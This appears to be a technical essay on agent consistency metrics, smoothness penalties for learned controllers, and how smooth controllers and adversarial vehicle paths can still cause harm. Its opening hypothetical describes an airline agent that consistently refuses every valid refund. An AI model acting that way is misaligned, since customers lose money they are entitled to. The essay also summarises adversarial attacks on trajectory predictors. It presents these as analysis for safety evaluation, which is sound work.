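An agent can score perfectly on outcome consistency and robustness to rewording while every customer with a valid refund claim loses money. For example, an airline agent might have ten tasks, five cancellations and five valid refund claims. In all five runs, and however the customer phrases the request, it carries out every cancellation correctly and refuses every refund. Its success rate *p* is 1 on each cancellation and 0 on each refund, so (2*p* − 1)² = 1 for every task and its outcome consistency is perfect. Its accuracy stays at 50% when requests are reworded, so its robustness to rewording is also 1.

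A second agent succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, so its accuracy is 80%, but its consistency is only 0.36. Real agents show a similar pattern on GAIA, a set of tasks involving web research and working with files. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 71.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.70.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistent failure is still easier to manage, because the same tasks fail every time and an engineer can find them, then fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. This holds for the first agent if someone checks its refunds against the policy. Comparing its runs with each other would not reveal the problem.

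### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do compare runs with the right answer. They run a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error comes from scatter.

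For a single test that a run either passes (1) or fails (0), the calculation is short. If the model passes with probability *p*, the average squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*, so error-incoherence equals the success rate. Outcome consistency uses the same variance, since (2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), but doesn't divide it by the error. With one such test per task, the two measures compare as follows:

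| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the tasks, always wrong on the rest | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Right in 4 runs out of 5 on every task | 80% | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Right in 1 run out of 5 on every task | 20% | 0.36 | 0.2 |

The second and third agents are equally consistent, but the second's error is mostly scatter and the third's is mostly systematic. An agent that makes few errors can therefore have a high error-incoherence.

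Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer half was still substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. This is their most convincing result, because neither question difficulty nor success rate explains it. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

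Some of the safety questions were open-ended, with no correct answer from which to measure bias. For these, Hägele and colleagues used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and measured how widely the lists scattered. The scatter also grew with reasoning length. This method measures the distance between texts, but a different model could give different distances.

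From these results they predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited because, they believe, training had given the models essentially the right objective for the tasks studied. They acknowledge that if the objective were wrong, systematic error could dominate as models improve.

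Averaging reduces the variable part. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem of the arm and the obstacle, because the model still picks one of the original options. But it wouldn't help the airline agent's customers, because the average of repeated refusals is still a refusal. It is also often impractical for agents that act in the world, where an action such as sending a payment changes the situation before the agent can try again.

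## How are networks trained to be smooth, and at what cost?

Engineers who want a smoother robot usually change how they train its network rather than average its repeated answers. Xie and colleagues attribute much of the jitter to the random variation that reinforcement learning adds to actions. This variation produces rapid back-and-forth signals, and the network learns to reproduce those that happen to earn high rewards.

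Filtering the finished network's output, instead of training the network to be smooth, can make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a well-trained network in their toy loop. Some made it overshoot and oscillate slightly, and one made it lose control completely, probably because the network had never learned how the system responds through a filter.

Most smoothing methods therefore add a penalty during training, which minimises

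task loss + λ × penalty.

The task loss is low when the network's reward is high, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. The methods differ in what they penalise and at which inputs.

### What each method penalises

In the table, *s* is the network's input, π(*s*) is its action before any random variation, and *J* is its Jacobian.

| Method | Main penalty | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CAPS, temporal term | ‖π(*s*ₜ) − π(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖ | successive states |
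| CAPS, spatial term | ‖π(*s*ₜ) − π(*s̄*)‖ | a state and a randomly perturbed copy *s̄* |
| L2C2 | difference between the actions at *s*ₜ and *s̃*, divided by a measure of distance | a state and a random point *s̃*, no further away in any input than the next state |
| Grad-CAPS | ‖(*a*ₜ₊₁ − *a*ₜ) − (*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁)‖, scaled by the overall movement | three successive actions |
| ASAP, spatial term | ‖π(*s*ₜ) − *m*(*s*ₜ₋₁)‖² | a state and the action *m* predicted from the previous state |
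| Lipschitz-constrained policies | ‖∇ₛ log *q*(*a*, *s*)‖², where *q* is the probability density of action *a* in state *s* | visited states and the actions tried there |
| Action-Jacobian penalty | sum of the squared entries of *J* | visited states |
| LipsNet++ | size of *J*, combined with a filter on the inputs | visited states |

CAPS, a method by Mysore and colleagues, draws the perturbed copy from a normal distribution whose width reflects the expected sensor error. Like an action-rate limit, its temporal term treats a steady turn into a bend the same as steering back and forth in steps of the same size.

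L2C2, short for "locally Lipschitz continuous constraint", adapts the perturbation to the robot's movement. If the next state differs from the current one by 0.4 m in position and 0.1 degrees in heading, L2C2 perturbs the position by up to 0.4 m and the heading by up to 0.1 degrees. L2C2 doesn't perturb an input that stays the same between the two states, so it doesn't train the network to tolerate errors in that input.

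Grad-CAPS, by Lee and colleagues, penalises the second difference instead, so an action that changes at a constant rate is not penalised. However, a network can also lower this penalty by making every change smaller, which would suppress useful movements. Grad-CAPS therefore multiplies the penalty by tanh(1/*d*), where *d* is the size of the overall movement from *a*ₜ₋₁ to *a*ₜ₊₁. For large *d* this is close to dividing by *d*, which makes the penalty nearly independent of the action's scale. But many controllers output actions between −1 and 1. With one action component, *d* is then at most 2, so the factor stays between 0.46 and 1 and the correction has little effect.

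Kwak and Hwang combine a version of this term with a new spatial term in ASAP. A second output of the network learns, through a separate loss, to predict the next action from the previous state. Since disturbances can lead to several next states, the best prediction is the average action over them. The spatial term pulls each actual action towards that prediction.

The next two methods in the table are more closely related than they look. Suppose the network's random actions follow a bell curve around π(*s*) with a fixed variance σ² in every component. Differentiating the logarithm of the density gives

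∇ₛ log *q* = *J*ᵀ(*a* − π(*s*)) / σ².

The squared length of this vector, averaged over the random actions, is the sum of the squared entries of *J*, divided by σ². Lipschitz-constrained policies therefore penalise the Jacobian on average, but each sample measures it in only one random direction. If training also adjusts σ, the network can reduce the penalty by acting more randomly, without becoming less sensitive.

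*DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this gradient penalty for a humanoid robot that walks over rough ground. The reward also penalises second differences of the action. The ablation experiments remove other parts of the system but not the gradient penalty, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

Xie and colleagues penalise the whole Jacobian directly. For the controller *a* = −(3*y* + 4θ), the penalty is 3² + 4² = 25. LipsNet++ also penalises the Jacobian's size, but first passes its inputs through a filter that splits them into waves of different frequencies and reassembles them. Kwak and Hwang say this is meant to treat noise and smoothness separately. The network trains with the filter in place, so it can adapt to the filter.

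### An average is not a bound

These penalties are averages over a batch of training data, so they can be low even when one jump is large. Suppose that the steering differs by 0.1 degrees in 999 pairs of states and by 3 degrees in one pair. The average squared difference is 0.019, the same as if every pair differed by 0.14 degrees. States that never appear in the training data don't affect the penalty, so it would miss the earlier controller's 20-degree jump at 3 m off centre.

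A Lipschitz bound limits the maximum, which is what L2C2 was designed to reduce. Its first version used an average because the maximum is too expensive to compute. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, co-written by L2C2's inventor, replaces the average with

*T* ln ∑ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*),

where the *x*ᵢ are the individual penalties in the batch and *T* is their average. Take four penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, so *T* is 2. An ordinary average gives each of them a weight of 0.25 when training adjusts the network. The new formula gives the largest a weight of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each.

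The formula's value here is 5.68. It can never be lower than the largest penalty in the batch, so a low value would mean that every penalty in that batch is low. It wouldn't limit the penalties for unsampled pairs, and training doesn't force the value below any particular limit. The lack of a strict cap is partly deliberate, because a cap could prevent abrupt actions that the task needs.

The redesign fixes two other faults in L2C2. L2C2 gives more weight to perturbed points close to the original state, and measures closeness by the largest perturbation of any input, relative to that input's allowed range. With 50 inputs, the largest is on average 98% of its range, so almost every point counts as distant and gets a low weight. L2C2 also compares actions using the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between probability distributions and can't exceed 1. When two distributions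 barely overlap, the distance is near 1 and hardly changes, so training gets almost no signal where over-reaction is worst. The redesign uses a measure without an upper limit.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* tests this on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms and 20 random seeds, adding noise to the observations. The original L2C2 had almost no benefit, while the new version was smoother in all six cases and performed better in all but one. Adding just one of the three changes to the original didn't help significantly. In a separate test where a simulated four-legged robot had to run fast, stronger smoothing reduced performance.

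### Why a penalty in the reward can fail

Engineers often penalise changes in action by subtracting *w*‖*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁‖² from the reward at each step, rather than adding a penalty to the loss. The reward combines smoothness with everything else in a single number, and the training algorithm has to discover by trial and error which changes to the network increase that number. With a penalty in the loss, the software can calculate directly how each of the network's parameters affects smoothness.

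Random variation in the actions makes this discovery harder. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, each joint command varies randomly with a variance of 0.01, so the squared difference between successive commands averages 0.02 per joint even if the network's intended command stays constant. When their simulated humanoid walked without smoothing, changes in the intended commands added at most 0.0031 per joint, less than a sixth as much. Most of the penalty therefore came from noise that the network couldn't reduce. Ahn and colleagues also cite reports that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

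Xie and colleagues trained the humanoid to imitate three recorded motions, with three training runs per method. The table shows the average squared change in action, where lower is smoother.

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.0031 | 0.148 | 0.053 |
| Reward penalty, *w* = 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Reward penalty, *w* = 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
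| Reward penalty, *w* = 1 | 0.0015 | failed to learn | 0.005 |
| Action-Jacobian penalty | 0.0014 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 0.0040 | 0.195 | 0.036 |

A reward penalty with a weight of 1 gave the smoothest footwork but prevented the humanoid from learning the backflip, while a weight of 0.01 did not make walking smoother. The Jacobian penalty worked on all three motions with one weight. However, a reward penalty with a well-chosen weight gave smoother motion on two of them, so its main disadvantage here is the need to tune it for each task. In principle, a reward penalty also has the advantage of counting future changes in action, so it can teach a car to slow down before a bend that would otherwise require abrupt steering, whereas a penalty in the loss treats the visited states as given.

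The poor result for the Lipschitz-constrained policy may come from its settings. Xie and colleagues write its penalty as ‖*J*ᵀ(*a* − π(*s*))‖², without the division by σ², and give it the same weight as their own penalty. If they used that expression as printed, it was on average a hundredth as strong as theirs, because the variance σ² was 0.01.

With an ordinary network, the Jacobian penalty made each training iteration take about 1.5 times as long and almost doubled the number of iterations needed. Xie and colleagues avoid this slowdown with a network that takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a matrix, which multiplies the robot's state to give the action. The matrix is the Jacobian, so penalising it takes almost no extra computation. This network also learned fastest on all three motions, though its backflip was less smooth than the ordinary network's with the same penalty.

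### What smoothing costs in performance

Mysore and colleagues had an early success with smoothness training on a quadrotor. In real flights, controllers trained with their method, CAPS, drew 4.86 amperes on average, 79% less than the 22.87 drawn by an earlier neural controller. But the average error in following the pilot's commands rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. A conventional controller drew 8.07 amperes with an error of only 5.01, so most of the saving was possible without losing accuracy. The earlier neural controller was also trained with a different reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

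Lee and colleagues found a clearer loss of performance on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. CAPS lowered its return, the total reward in a run, from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS kept the return at 13,092 but reduced the average change in action by only 10%, compared with 39% for CAPS. On a simulated humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced the average change by about a third, while the return rose from 7,530 to 8,014.

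In October 2026, Ahn and colleagues compared most of these methods with their own, CATS. CATS uses the squared temporal penalty from CAPS without the spatial term and increases λ steadily from zero during training. They tested five simulated tasks with two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and trained each combination ten times. In the table below, Ant is a four-legged robot and Hopper is a one-legged robot. Each cell gives the average return (higher is better), followed by the smoothness score (lower is better).

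| Method | Ant, PPO | Hopper, PPO | Ant, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1,411 / 1.464 | 2,658 / 1.162 | 3,656 / 2.286 |
| CAPS | 1,873 / 1.222 | 2,440 / 0.471 | 3,482 / 2.264 |
| L2C2 (original) | 1,262 / 1.515 | 2,704 / 1.502 | 2,927 / 2.276 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354 / 1.180 | 3,309 / 0.578 | 3,609 / 1.940 |
| ASAP | 2,807 / 1.111 | 2,780 / 0.441 | 3,588 / 1.383 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,297 / 0.266 | 1,878 / 0.543 | 4,283 / 2.264 |
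| CATS | 2,973 / 0.127 | 3,002 / 0.222 | 4,251 / 0.557 |

Across the ten combinations of task and algorithm, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average. It also doubled the return on Ant with PPO, so smoothing doesn't always reduce performance. Many of the apparent losses are uncertain. For example, CAPS lowered Hopper's return by 218, but the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 600 either side of each average. Only three losses in the full comparison have intervals that don't overlap with and without smoothing, all with LipsNet++ and PPO. The worst was on Pendulum, where the return fell from −218 to −671 and the actions also became less smooth.

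Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for this comparison, choosing the smoothest setting with an acceptable return, if there was one. For the other four methods, they used settings collected for the ASAP paper, which two of them had written. CATS may therefore be smoother partly because they looked for a stronger smoothing setting.

A separate experiment addresses this problem by comparing methods at similar smoothness scores on Hopper and Walker, a two-legged robot. Ahn and colleagues varied the strength of the temporal CAPS term alone, the spatial CAPS term alone, and LipsNet++. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but the temporal term preserved much more of the return under strong smoothing. This is better evidence than the main table that penalising only successive states interferes less with the task.

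They also added noise to the observations of the trained Hopper and Walker controllers. At the highest noise level, each reading could be off by up to half its normal standard deviation. Hopper's return with PPO fell from 2,658 to 1,343 without smoothing and from 3,002 to 1,743 with CATS. CATS had a higher return and a lower smoothness score than the unsmoothed network at every noise level, but it wasn't always the best method. On Walker with PPO, the smoothness score rose from 0.407 to 1.116 with CATS and from 0.505 to 0.961 with full CAPS, so a spatial penalty can still help when the sensors are very noisy.

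Smoothing helped more on a real robot arm that had to hold its gripper near a target. In simulation, PPO without smoothing kept the gripper within 10 cm of the target for one second in every test, but on the real arm it oscillated and succeeded on only 3 of 36 targets. CAPS succeeded on 18 and CATS on 26. Ahn and colleagues deployed only one trained network per method, so the difference between CAPS and CATS could be due to chance.

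### From the start, or later?

A strong penalty early in training can stop a network from discovering how to do the task. Kwak and Hwang suspect this happened when ASAP was used to train a simulated arm to lift a cube. The average return hardly changed, but the standard deviation doubled, which they attribute to too little exploration in some runs.

Ahn and colleagues tested the timing of the penalty on Ant, Hopper and Walker, with both algorithms. They compared CATS, which gradually raises the penalty weight from 0 to λ, with constant weights of λ and λ/2. CATS gave the highest return in five of the six cases. It was also smoother than the constant λ/2 in five cases, although both have the same average weight. On Ant with SAC, the return was 4,251 with CATS, 3,129 with λ/2 and 2,572 with λ. This is the only case in which the confidence interval for CATS lies entirely above both others. The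 constant λ still gave smoother actions in that case, with a score of 0.290 compared with 0.557 for CATS.

Waiting could also have a disadvantage, because Mysore and colleagues noticed in their toy loop that networks which began to oscillate early in training seemed unable to stop later. The gradual increase doesn't seem to have caused this problem in Ahn and colleagues' experiments, possibly because a weak penalty is already active near the start.

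Smoothing from the start can also work if training lasts long enough. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* describes a real four-legged robot trained with the new L2C2 at constant strength. After 8,000 of 20,000 training iterations, it followed speed commands less accurately than one trained without the penalty. By the end, the difference was no longer significant, and the smoothed robot used less energy. It also kept its balance during sudden sideways commands that made the other robot fall.

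## What harm can a perfectly smooth controller do?

A network can bring all of these training penalties to zero by always returning the same action. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its controller returns no steering and no braking whatever it observes. The controller's Lipschitz constant is 0, and because its action never changes, it passes every action-rate limit and satisfies temporal consistency for any choice of δ and ε. The car's jerk is also 0 until it hits the wall. A controller that brakes for the wall cannot match all of these figures.

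### A reversed sign and a slow drift

Smooth controllers that do respond to their observations can fail too. For the cart on a track, now without the sensor delay, the position changes from *x* to *x* + 0.1*u* every tenth of a second, where *u* is the commanded speed. With *u* = −*x*, the next position is 0.9*x*, so the cart closes 10% of the remaining distance at every step. If the sign is flipped to *u* = +*x*, the next position is 1.1*x*, and the distance grows by 10% at every step. A cart that starts 1 cm from its goal is then more than 10 m away after 73 steps, or 7.3 seconds.

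Both controllers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both also satisfy the strict form of temporal consistency with *L* = 1, because the command changes by exactly as much as the position. An action-rate limit eventually distinguishes them. The command changes by a tenth of the distance to the goal at each step, so the runaway cart exceeds a limit of 0.5 m/s per step once it is more than 5 m from its goal. But real motors have a top speed, and if this one can't exceed 1 m/s, neither controller's command ever changes by more than 0.1 m/s per step. The runaway cart then rolls away at a steady 1 m/s without ever exceeding a limit of 0.1 m/s per step.

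A steady drift is even harder to catch. Suppose a car's controller chooses a target position across the lane, and the car reaches it within one step. The controller π(*y*) = *y* keeps the car where it is, and π(*y*) = *y* + 0.02 moves it 2 cm to the right at every step. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and satisfy strict temporal consistency. The drifting car passes any limit above 2 cm per step, and its second differences are 0. With 0.85 m to spare, it crosses the lane line after 43 steps, or 4.3 seconds. In general, a drift of *c* per step passes any step limit above *c* and moves the system by *cT* after *T* steps, so lowering the limit can delay the car's leaving its lane but cannot prevent it.

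All three constraints apply only to how a controller's actions compare with each other, not to the wall, the goal or the lane. Ruling out these failures therefore requires another constraint on where the system may go.

### Slowing a path down

The drift suggests a more general argument. Let *p*(*t*) be any smooth path that takes *T* seconds and ends somewhere harmful, and follow it *k* times more slowly:

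*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*/*k*).

The new path passes through the same points and ends in the same place, but takes *kT* seconds. Each differentiation brings out another factor of 1/*k*, so

*q*′ = *p*′/*k*, *q*″ = *p*″/*k*², *q*‴ = *p*‴/*k*³.

Following the same path at half the pace halves the velocity, cuts the acceleration to a quarter and cuts the jerk to an eighth. Slowing the motion by a large enough factor *k* therefore satisfies any positive limits a designer sets on these quantities, so limits on derivatives alone don't rule out any destination that a smooth path can reach.

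For example, let a car keep its forward speed while it moves 3.5 m sideways into the oncoming lane. Its sideways position follows a standard S-shaped curve, 3.5(10*s*³ − 15*s*⁴ + 6*s*⁵), where *s* is the fraction of the time that has passed. The peak values are as follows:

| Duration | Sideways speed | Sideways acceleration | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3.3 m/s | 5.1 m/s² | 26 m/s³ |
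| 4 s | 1.6 m/s | 1.3 m/s² | 3.3 m/s³ |
| 8 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.3 m/s² | 0.4 m/s³ |

Even if the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ in UN Regulation No 171 applied at every instant, alongside the usual limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration, the car could still reach the oncoming lane in about 3.5 seconds, a second and a half later than in the two-second version. Tightening the jerk limit adds relatively little time, because making the manoeuvre *k* times longer divides the jerk by *k*³. A limit of 0.005 m/s³, a thousand times lower, would make the manoeuvre only ten times longer, about 35 seconds.

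The same argument applies to Lipschitz bounds. If the action is a speed and the controller is *u* = *f*(*x*), dividing *f* by *k* sends the system along the same path *k* times more slowly and makes the Lipschitz constant *k* times smaller. With *u* = 0.1*x*, the runaway cart has a constant of 0.1. Its distance from the goal grows by 1% per step, so it takes about 70 seconds instead of 7 to get from 1 cm to 10 m away. Since the action depends only on the current observation, a lower constant also makes temporal consistency easier to satisfy.

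### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that the machine can follow the slowed path and has unlimited time. A humanoid robot can't do a backflip at half speed, because gravity pulls it down at the usual rate.

A car that is already moving fast can't follow every slowed path either, because slowing its whole path by a factor of *k* would require it to start at 1/*k* of its actual speed. It can still slow its sideways motion, as in the table, but it then needs more road. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the pavement 20 m ahead, and the car would have to move 2 m sideways to hit them. At a steady 20 m/s, the car draws level with the pedestrian in one second, and in that time the two limits of Regulation 171 allow it to move at most about 1.3 m sideways. So here smoothness limits do exclude a harmful destination, but they also exclude harmless ones for the same reason, such as a stop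 just short of a nearby obstacle.

Slowing down can also reduce the harm itself. A robot arm that bumps into a worker at a tenth of its original speed has a hundredth of the kinetic energy. But the lower speed helps little if the arm keeps pushing and pins the worker against a wall, or if the harm comes from other vehicles, as it does in the oncoming lane.

### Endless failures in controllers with good scores

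These examples are artificial, since no engineer would deliberately train a controller to run away from its goal. But learned controllers with good average scores can fail in similar ways. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) trained a deep network to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum, and fitted short formulas to its behaviour. They then searched for starting positions from which the pendulum never settles upright.

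Rounding errors may be the reason a simulated orbit seems to go round forever, so they proved that some of these orbits exist. For an orbit of *m* steps, they defined a function *G* that collects the differences between each state and the state that the simulator computes from the one before. An exact orbit is a point where *G* is zero. Starting from an approximate orbit, their program applies the correction *T*(*x*) = *x* − *A* *G*(*x*), where *A* is a matrix chosen so that *T* moves *x* closer to a zero of *G*. Suppose the correction moves the approximate orbit by at most *Y* and multiplies the distance between any two nearby points by at most *q*, where *q* < 1. Then exactly one true orbit lies within *Y*/(1 − *q*) of the approximate one, provided the shrinking holds over that whole distance. For example, if *Y* = 10⁻¹⁰ and *q* = 0.5, the true orbit is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ away. The program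 calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the exact values, so rounding can't invalidate the proof.

Each step subtracts points for the pendulum's angle from upright, its speed and the torque applied, so the best possible score is 0. Over 200 steps, the deep network averaged −149, a formula from earlier research averaged −150, and two formulas that Cyranka and colleagues fitted averaged −165 and −207. Endless orbits have been proven to exist for the −207 formula under the same simulator settings used in training, and the pendulum loses at least 0.18 points at every step on them. Endless orbits have also been proven for the −150 formula, but only with a different time step or calculation method in the simulator. On those orbits, the pendulum keeps rotating in one direction.

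How smooth are these controllers? Cyranka and colleagues didn't measure this. The formula with the score of −150 divides by the cosine of the angle, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The one with the score of −207 simplifies to roughly

*a* = −(2.5ω + 8.04 sin θ) cos θ − 0.69 sin θ,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω the speed of rotation. Over the pendulum's limited range of speeds its slopes are finite, but it isn't gentle. Near the upright position, a tilt of 0.1 radians changes the command by about 0.9, and the motor accepts only commands between −2 and 2.

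The worst run the search found for one of the fitted formulas was probably perfectly smooth. It scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which is −π² per step, the score of a pendulum hanging motionless straight down. At the bottom both sin θ and ω are 0, so both fitted formulas output no torque. A slight nudge would start the pendulum swinging, though, because near the bottom the formulas push it in whichever direction it is already moving.

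A more troubling example comes from a harder task, in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. In one run of a fitted formula, the pole settled at a tilt of about 0.01 radians while the cart moved faster and faster. Holding that tilt takes a constant acceleration, here about 0.1 m/s², so the jerk is close to zero. The reward depends only on the pole's angle, so it was almost at its maximum at every step. Cyranka and colleagues had switched off the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track, and the simulator used a different calculation method from the one in training. But they also proved that the formula has very bad runs of 2,000 steps under the training settings.

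The deep networks did better than the formulas. On the pendulum, the search found no stable endless orbits for the deep network. On the cart and pole, the deep network's proven endless orbits are only small wobbles near the upright position. When Cyranka and colleagues halved the simulator's time step, however, the search found runs in which the deep network also let the cart run away. The results are stronger evidence against relying on average scores than against smoothness limits, since only a few of the failures were clearly smooth.

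### Ordinary-looking paths that mislead a self-driving car

A vehicle on a plausible path can also cause harm through another car's reaction to it. Self-driving cars use networks called trajectory predictors to forecast where nearby vehicles will go, based on where they have just been. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, computed small changes to a vehicle's recent path that make these forecasts as wrong as possible. They shifted the path by at most 1 m and kept the vehicle's speed, acceleration and jerk within three standard deviations of the average in the data. Across ten combinations of predictor and dataset, the average forecast error rose by 167%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half the width of a lane.

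In one simulated case, a vehicle drove straight beside a self-driving car, with its path shifted by at most 0.5 m over three seconds. The average leftward error in the self-driving car's forecast of the vehicle's path rose from 0.18 to 1.27 m, so the vehicle seemed to be changing lanes. The self-driving car's planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s², which could cause a rear-end collision.

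Limits based on a dataset's averages can be looser than they seem. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, point out that the highest acceleration in one of these datasets is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Under realistic limits, the same attack raised one predictor's error only from 1.83 to 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m under the original limits. They then designed a stronger attack that keeps the path drivable by changing the acceleration and curvature in a model of the vehicle. This attack raised the error to 3.39 m.

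Cao and colleagues also simulated the attack's effects on a self-driving car that replans every half second. With one planning method, the attack led to collisions in 12 of 150 scenes. With another, the car collided in 7 scenes and left the road in 23. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements, so they couldn't swerve or brake to avoid a crash as real drivers might.

A drivable path isn't necessarily smooth. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their misleading paths changed acceleration unusually often, so they smoothed every observed path before the predictor used it. This reduced the error under attack by only 13% and raised the error on normal paths by 28%. Jitter therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not most of it. *SA-Attack* (2024) builds its paths with a model of continuous curvature to avoid sudden changes of direction. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026)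 instead sets no explicit physical limits and relies on keeping its paths close to the original. Shifts below 0.45 m made vehicles appear to begin a different manoeuvre in 41 to 81% of attempts, but the method doesn't guarantee that a real car could drive these paths smoothly.

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) reports the most sceptical test. It used left turns that people had made in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. Attacks that shift positions directly, including that of Zhang and colleagues, needed average accelerations above 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can produce. One such attack raised the average forecast error from 0.115 to 4.045 m. Schumann and colleagues then changed only the acceleration and curvature, within limits, and also kept the vehicle's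 later path close to the original. The error rose to just 0.25 m, so most of the original effect had come from impossible driving.

However, a forecast with a small error can miss a collision. Schumann and colleagues also searched for paths that end in a crash the predictor doesn't forecast. About 72% of the resulting paths were on a collision course, but fewer than 2% of the predictor's forecasts for them included a collision. In the part of the path given to the predictor, the largest shift averaged 5 to 7 cm, and acceleration averaged about 0.85 m/s², compared with 0.51 m/s² in the original driving. The search didn't limit jerk, so acceleration could still change sharply from one step to the next.

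This result may have more to do with forecasting than with the network. The observed paths are almost the same whether or not the driver later turns into the oncoming car, so any predictor that relies on past positions would struggle to tell the two cases apart. The self-driving car in these scenes drives straight ahead at constant speed, so its actions are as smooth as those of the car heading for the wall, and it crashes because it doesn't react.

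### Do smooth failures leave people time to react?

One argument for smoothness limits is that a gradual failure is better than a sudden one because it leaves people time to intervene. This is true if someone notices the failure early enough to react while harm can still be prevented.

A jerk limit helps to calculate this. In τ seconds, a machine with speed *v*, acceleration *a* and a jerk limit of *J* can travel at most

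*v*τ + *a*τ²/2 + *J*τ³/6

in any given direction. Suppose that a robot arm moves steadily at 5 cm/s towards a worker half a metre away, that its jerk can't exceed 1 m/s³, and that the worker needs one second to press the stop button. The arm moves at most 5 + 17 = 22 cm in that time, which leaves 28 cm for it to stop. The reply holds here, and the jerk limit is part of the reason. For a car at 20 m/s, the first term alone is 20 m after one second, whatever the jerk limit.

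A jerk limit helps only slightly more with sideways motion, which starts from zero. Under the limits of Regulation 171, a driver has about one second before a wrongly steering car crosses the lane line. Because the sideways distance grows with the cube of the time, giving the driver two seconds would require a jerk limit about eight times lower, roughly 0.6 m/s³. The car would also be much slower to steer around an obstacle.

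Some of the available time also passes before anyone can notice a problem. The runaway cart with *u* = +*x* takes 73 steps to get from 1 cm to 10 m from its goal. Someone who notices the error only when it reaches 1 m has 24 steps, or 2.4 seconds, left. The driver of a drifting car has a similar problem, because the first few centimetres look like ordinary wandering within the lane.

A constant action produces no change in the car's motion for the driver to notice, so the driver has to realise that the car should have begun to brake and hasn't. At 20 m/s, gentle braking at 3 m/s² must begin 67 m before the wall, while hard braking at 8 m/s² can wait until 25 m. The car covers the 42 m between these points in 2.1 seconds, so the driver has that long to recognise the failure and start braking hard. The driver's braking must also be exempt from the smoothness limit. If braking could increase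 by only 1 m/s² per tenth of a second, it would take 0.8 seconds to reach 8 m/s², and the car would need more than 25 m to stop.

The crashes that Schumann and colleagues constructed left even less time. They tested the predictor when the self-driving car could only just stop before the intersection, and the predictor was still misled 1.2 seconds before a potential collision. The other vehicle's approach gave no useful warning because it matched a safe turn.

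Extra time also doesn't help if nobody is watching, which can happen when one person supervises many robots or a machine runs unattended overnight. A pendulum on one of the proven endless orbits would keep going round all night with its motor running.

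## What safe behaviour does a smoothness limit forbid?

The limits that slow a dangerous movement down also slow the movements that avoid danger. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when an obstacle appears, and it can brake at 7 m/s². If full braking starts at once, the car stops in

15² / (2 × 7) = 16.1 m.

Now cap the jerk at 5 m/s³. Braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s, which leaves 10.1 m/s, and it covers

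15 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 18.7 m.

From there it brakes at the full 7 m/s² and needs another 10.1² / (2 × 7) = 7.3 m, so it stops after 26.0 m. It passes the 16.1 m point after 1.157 seconds, while braking is still building up. Its speed there is 15 − ½ × 5 × 1.157² ≈ 11.7 m/s, so it still has about 60% of its initial kinetic energy.

The same steps give a general formula. If the initial speed is *v*, full braking is *a* and the build-up takes τ = *a*/*J* seconds, the cap lengthens the stop by

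*v*τ/2 − *a*τ²/24,

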